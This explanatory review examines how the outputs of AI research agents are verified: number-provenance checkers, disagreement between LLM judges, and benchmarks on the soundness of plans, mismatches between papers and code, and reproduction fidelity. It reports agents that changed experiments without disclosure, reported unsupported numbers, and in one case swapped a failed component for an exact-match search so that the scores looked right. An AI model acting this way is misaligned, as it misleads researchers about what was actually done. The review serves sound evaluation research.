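An automatic check that searches the agent's files for each number in the paper accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples.

One paper, for instance, reported a result of 0.1000 for a model that reads raw sensor data. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, so a check that only searches for the number would pass it. But the entry that best fits the paper's sentence is a training setting, and the annotators found that the number was not the result the paper described.

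Large collections of files also contain so many numbers that almost any short one will turn up by chance. Suppose an agent's files hold 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the paper reports a result to three decimal places. The probability that an invented value matches at least one entry is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured the real rate by adding 7 to the last decimal place of each reported number. 88% of these wrong values matched something.

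### A checker that looks for the source

Their alternative is a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It works as follows:

1. It extracts each number from the paper with the words around it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number typed there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
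3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number and scores how well their labels fit. The score is S / √(A × P), where P is the number of distinct words around the number in the paper, S is how many of them also appear in the entry's label, and A is the number of distinct words in the two together.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which differ from the real number only in the last digits. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and every decoy scores lower.

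If a sentence has eight relevant words and a label has four, three of them shared, the score is 3/√(9 × 8), or 0.35. In one real case, a paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. The best match for 0.1000 scored 0.11 and narrowly failed.

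The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those (92%) to the right source. However, it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper. In the sample set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers also had the right source, so a missing certificate is poor evidence of a mistake. A certificate is good evidence that a number has the right source, but it doesn't show that the experiment was sound.

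Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the annotators saw. It accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The checker accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. Among numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were right, so it makes sense to use them together.

Across 99 papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5's papers passed about 93% of the LLM judge's integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. Only two or three of the judge's criteria per paper were about tracing numbers, so the judge may have checked little beyond the main results.

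The gap between agents may partly reflect how clearly they label their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because the checker found about half of the properly sourced numbers for Sol and the other agents alike. But they drew about 40% of each agent's sample from certified numbers, which would make those rates look similar anyway. The Astra figure also comes from only four papers.

### When a second judge passes twice as many papers

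As a judge, GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict in all four gradings on 90% of the criteria. This shows that its verdicts are repeatable, but it could be making the same mistakes each time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers that GPT-6 Astra had graded, using the same instructions and rubrics. Opus passed 12 for integrity, while Astra had passed six. Opus passed seven papers that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. The two models agreed on individual integrity criteria 81% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most verdicts were passes (kappa = 0.38).

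All-or-nothing grading turns small differences between judges into large differences in pass rate. With about 18 integrity criteria per paper, a judge that independently fails each one 10% of the time will pass 15% of papers, while one that fails each 5% of the time will pass 40%. One judge's pass rate is therefore hard to interpret as an absolute figure, but both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, the Claude agents second and the open-weight models last.

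There is weak evidence that judges favour models from their own company. Opus marked 8.6 percentage points fewer criteria as failed than Astra did on papers by Claude agents, and 2.2 points fewer on papers by OpenAI agents. The difference between these two gaps is not statistically significant, and the OpenAI agents had few failures even under Astra. In relative terms, the failure rate was lower under Opus than under Astra by almost two-thirds for the OpenAI agents and by about half for the Claude agents. The two judges also ran in different scaffolds with different access to files.

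No specialist settled the disagreements, so no one knows which judge was closer to the truth.

### Judges that approve unsound plans

An agent that designs its own research must also judge a plan before there are any results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. The reference answers come from the soundness scores ICLR reviewers gave the full papers. Ho and colleagues kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and excluded those with middling scores.

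With a standard prompt, 12 models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which best distinguished sound from unsound proposals with the standard prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one.

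Neither prompt filters ideas well. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, of which 20 are sound. With the standard prompt, the average model would approve about 18 sound ideas and 59 unsound ones, so only 24% of the approved ideas would be sound. With the strict prompt, it would approve about seven sound ideas and 16 unsound ones, which raises the share to 31% but rejects most of the sound ideas.

The reviewers had seen results that the models had not, so the comparison might be unfair. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals using the same information as the models. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

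Only one researcher judged each proposal, so there is no direct measure of agreement between them. But the published scores are detailed enough to work out how often they agreed with the conference reviewers: on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80% (kappa of about 0.53). The same arithmetic gives a human score to set beside the models':

| Who judged the 327 proposals | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved |
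|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 92% | 58% |
| 12 models, standard prompt (average) | 35% | 84% |
| 12 models, strict prompt (average) | 84% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict prompt | 92% | 26% |

The table uses the conference reviewers' scores as the reference. The researchers rejected many proposals that the reviewers had rated sound, which suggests that a plan without results is hard for anyone to judge. The researchers still did much better than the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the same share of unsound proposals as the researchers did but approved fewer than half as many of the sound ones.

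The models do detect obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The benchmark also requires a single overall verdict, and a rubric with specific criteria may make judges less generous. GPT-6 Astra was strict when it judged integrity, failing 114 of 135 papers, but the benchmark's 12 models do not include it or any other model released since the spring of 2026.

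### Mismatches between papers and code

A judge has to compare the finished paper with what the agent did. Earlier tests of error detection, such as SPOT (2025), used published papers with known faults. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) point out in *SCICOQA* that the retraction notes behind such tests are often vague and that the models see only the paper. Their benchmark also includes the code.

The dataset has 635 mismatches between papers and code. Of these, 92 are real mismatches that programmers reported on GitHub or that researchers found when they tried to reproduce the work. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering the code of real projects. In one real case, the paper describes a neural network layer that multiplies its input by one learned number and adds another. The code first converts both numbers to values between 0 and 1, which limits what the layer can do.

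Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and listed mismatches between the two. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper never mentioned. A model can check the code for a step that the paper describes. Omissions are harder to find because code contains many details that papers leave out, and the model has to decide which ones matter.

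The mismatches that models reported were usually real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked reports that did not match a known answer for 20 papers, and found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct. Mismatches reported by such a judge are therefore worth checking, but there is little reassurance when it reports none. If half of all papers contain one serious mismatch, and a judge finds 46.7% of these mismatches without raising false alarms, a paper for which it reports none still has about a 35% chance of containing one.

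If judges miss as many mismatches in papers by agents, *Into the Unknown* undercounts integrity failures. But the comparison is loose because GPT-6 Astra is newer, could explore the agent's files and had specific criteria to check, whereas the models in SciCoQA received everything in one long prompt.

### Experiments that run but test something else

A paper can match its code perfectly and still report an experiment that could not answer the question. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, built a scaffold called ABE-Ralph to catch such cases when agents reproduce machine-learning papers. Before the work starts, the scaffold records what the paper requires, including the data, the essential parts of the method, the comparison methods and the measures of success. Afterwards it runs three checks:

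- Whether the new method still beats the older one, with a score close to the published one.
- Whether the procedure tests the paper's claim.
- Whether the code contains the essential parts of the method.

Of 30 attempted reproductions, 93% ran successfully, but only 13 passed all three checks. The other 17 had these faults, with some runs in several categories:

- 16 stopped before completing the required experiments.
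- 6 changed the experiment without saying so, for example by training for fewer rounds.
- 5 replaced an essential part of the method with something trivial.
- 4 were too small to show the advantage that the paper claimed.
- 2 had the right numbers under the wrong names.

In one run, the agent was reproducing a system that retrieves documents and then writes an answer. The answer-writing part failed, so the agent replaced it with a search for exact matches. The scores looked right even though the agent had trained nothing.

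The undersized experiments are harder to spot because they report nothing false. In one small-scale run, simple image models outperformed U-Net, which the original paper had found to be better. The numbers came from the right run, so they could pass a provenance check. But it is a mistake to treat the result as evidence against the original claim, because U-Net's advantage may appear only with more data or training.

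Both kinds of fault support Yu and colleagues' argument that plausible numbers are a weak test. ABE-Ralph's average score fell by only 0.7 points out of 100 when they switched off the check on numerical results, compared with 5.5 points when they switched off the check on the experiment's logic. But the counts come from ABE-Ralph's own automatic checks, so they are only as reliable as those checks. The two cases of wrong names are also closer to clerical errors than to bad science.

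### What experts put in a rubric

Experts can decide what a good answer needs without grading it themselves. For OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, released June 2026), 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote 750 tasks, such as interpreting an experiment, designing a piece of DNA or criticising a study. The model answers once, without feedback, so the benchmark tests scientific judgement on self-contained problems rather than whole investigations.

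Each task has its own rubric, with an average of 25 criteria worth different numbers of points. An answer's score is the share of points it earns, and the passing score is 70%.

One task concerns a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease, an antibody that blocks PILRA, a protein on immune cells. Researchers tested it in mice that had weakened immune systems and carried human microglia, the brain's immune cells. The antibody reproduced the effects of removing the PILRA gene, including less brain inflammation. The model must assess the strength and limitations of this evidence and determine whether it is enough to support the treatment.

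The rubric has 72 points. Nine are for explaining that the mice can't show whether any dose would be both safe and effective, nine more are for noting that PILRA also restrains inflammation outside the brain, and five are for concluding that the evidence is insufficient.

An answer that gives only the right verdict therefore scores 7%, so a lucky guess earns little. But an answer that lists every limitation and then reaches the opposite verdict could score 67 out of 72, or 93%. The rubric also gives no points for explaining what the evidence does support, although the question is about how strong the evidence is. A scientist deciding whether to fund the treatment would probably give the verdict more weight than the rubric does.

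When a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts reviewing it had to agree. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and 96.5% agreed that the tasks had a sound scientific basis. These figures show agreement about the questions and rubrics, not about how many points an answer deserves.

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* calls the benchmark "externally expert-judged", which is misleading. In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) quotes OpenAI's Joy Jiao as saying that outside experts designed the rubrics but GPT-5.5 graded the answers. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which experts regraded some of the answers, but do not give its results.

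The omission matters because the grader was also one of the five models tested. GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 23.6%. A slight bias toward answers in the style of OpenAI's models could explain the two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. It is less likely to explain why GPT-Rosalind passed 45% of the text-only tasks but 28% of those with files or links.

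### Checking a report one statement at a time

Experts graded the output of Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, the company behind BixBench3. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad goal. Kosmos then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses, and writes several reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to verify them. The scientists did not see the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to repeat the analysis in their own way or search the literature for themselves, and then mark each statement "supported" or "refuted". Overall, they supported 79.4%. The percentages for each type of statement correspond to these counts:

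| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Repeating an analysis can catch errors that tracing a number to its source can't. If Kosmos copied a value correctly from a faulty analysis, a provenance checker would accept it, but a scientist who repeated the analysis might get a different answer. Studies that gave many teams the same data showed that a different answer isn't always a better one, so some of the "refuted" statements may be defensible.

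The experts supported only 11 of the 19 interpretations, a lower rate than the overall figure, although with so few statements the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%. This weakness matters most because a report's conclusions are usually interpretations. The three reports contributed an average of 34 statements each, of which about seven were wrong, and a reader wouldn't know which ones.

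Mitchener and colleagues also asked research groups that had worked with Kosmos how long its findings would have taken them. The average answer was 6.1 months. A separate calculation, which allowed 15 minutes for each paper Kosmos read and two hours for each analysis, gave 4.1 months. It counts right and wrong analyses equally, so it measures the amount of work rather than its value.

In one project, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice to find out why cooling protects the brain from injury. Like the scientists who had collected the data, it concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, its estimates matched theirs almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). But both analyses used the same measurements, so the match shows that Kosmos calculated the changes correctly, not that recycling protects the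 brain. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data couldn't rule out another source for these chemicals. Identifying the source would take a new experiment.

### What a laboratory test can confirm

Researchers did test a proposal from Robin, an earlier agent from the same group. In 2025, Robin suggested treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. The drugs it proposed included ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. When researchers gave ripasudil to retinal cells in the laboratory, the cells took up more material, as Robin had predicted.

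A result like this is stronger evidence than a judge's approval because it doesn't depend on how convincing the proposal sounds. Suppose 5% of such proposals are right, and a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. Each positive result then multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by 0.80/0.05 = 16. One positive test raises the probability from 5% to 46%, and a second, independent positive test raises it to 93%.

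An experiment provides evidence only about the claim it tests. If cells in a dish clear more debris, it would still take a clinical trial to show that patients would keep their sight. A negative result can also be ambiguous, because the dose may have been too low or the test may not have worked.

A single confirmation is also weak evidence of how good the system is. If an agent made 50 worthless proposals and a laboratory tested each one once, with the same 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A company that announced only that success would look the same as one whose agent was right the first time. Leaving out the failures also makes the success itself harder to judge, because the 5% starting figure in the calculation above has to come from the system's record.

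### Why laboratory benchmarks stay small

Measuring a success rate takes many experiments. If about 20% of an agent's proposals are right, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time, a laboratory would need to test about 290 proposals from each. At five tests a week, that would take more than two years, and both agents would be out of date by then.

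The results are also hard to reuse, because each model proposes different new hypotheses that need their own tests. BioMysteryBench, by contrast, can grade any number of agents against a completed experiment, as long as the answer stays secret. Laboratories will also choose the hypotheses that look most promising or cost least to test, so even a complete list of results may not represent what the agent usually produces.

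A small benchmark could still give an unbiased estimate if its organisers registered every proposal in advance, chose some at random to test and published all the results. With 30 tests and six successes, the estimated success rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 39%. That interval is too wide to rank similar models, but it would show whether an agent was usually wrong. If the organisers mixed in proposals from human specialists and the laboratory didn't know which were which, the same experiments would also show how the agent compared with the specialists.
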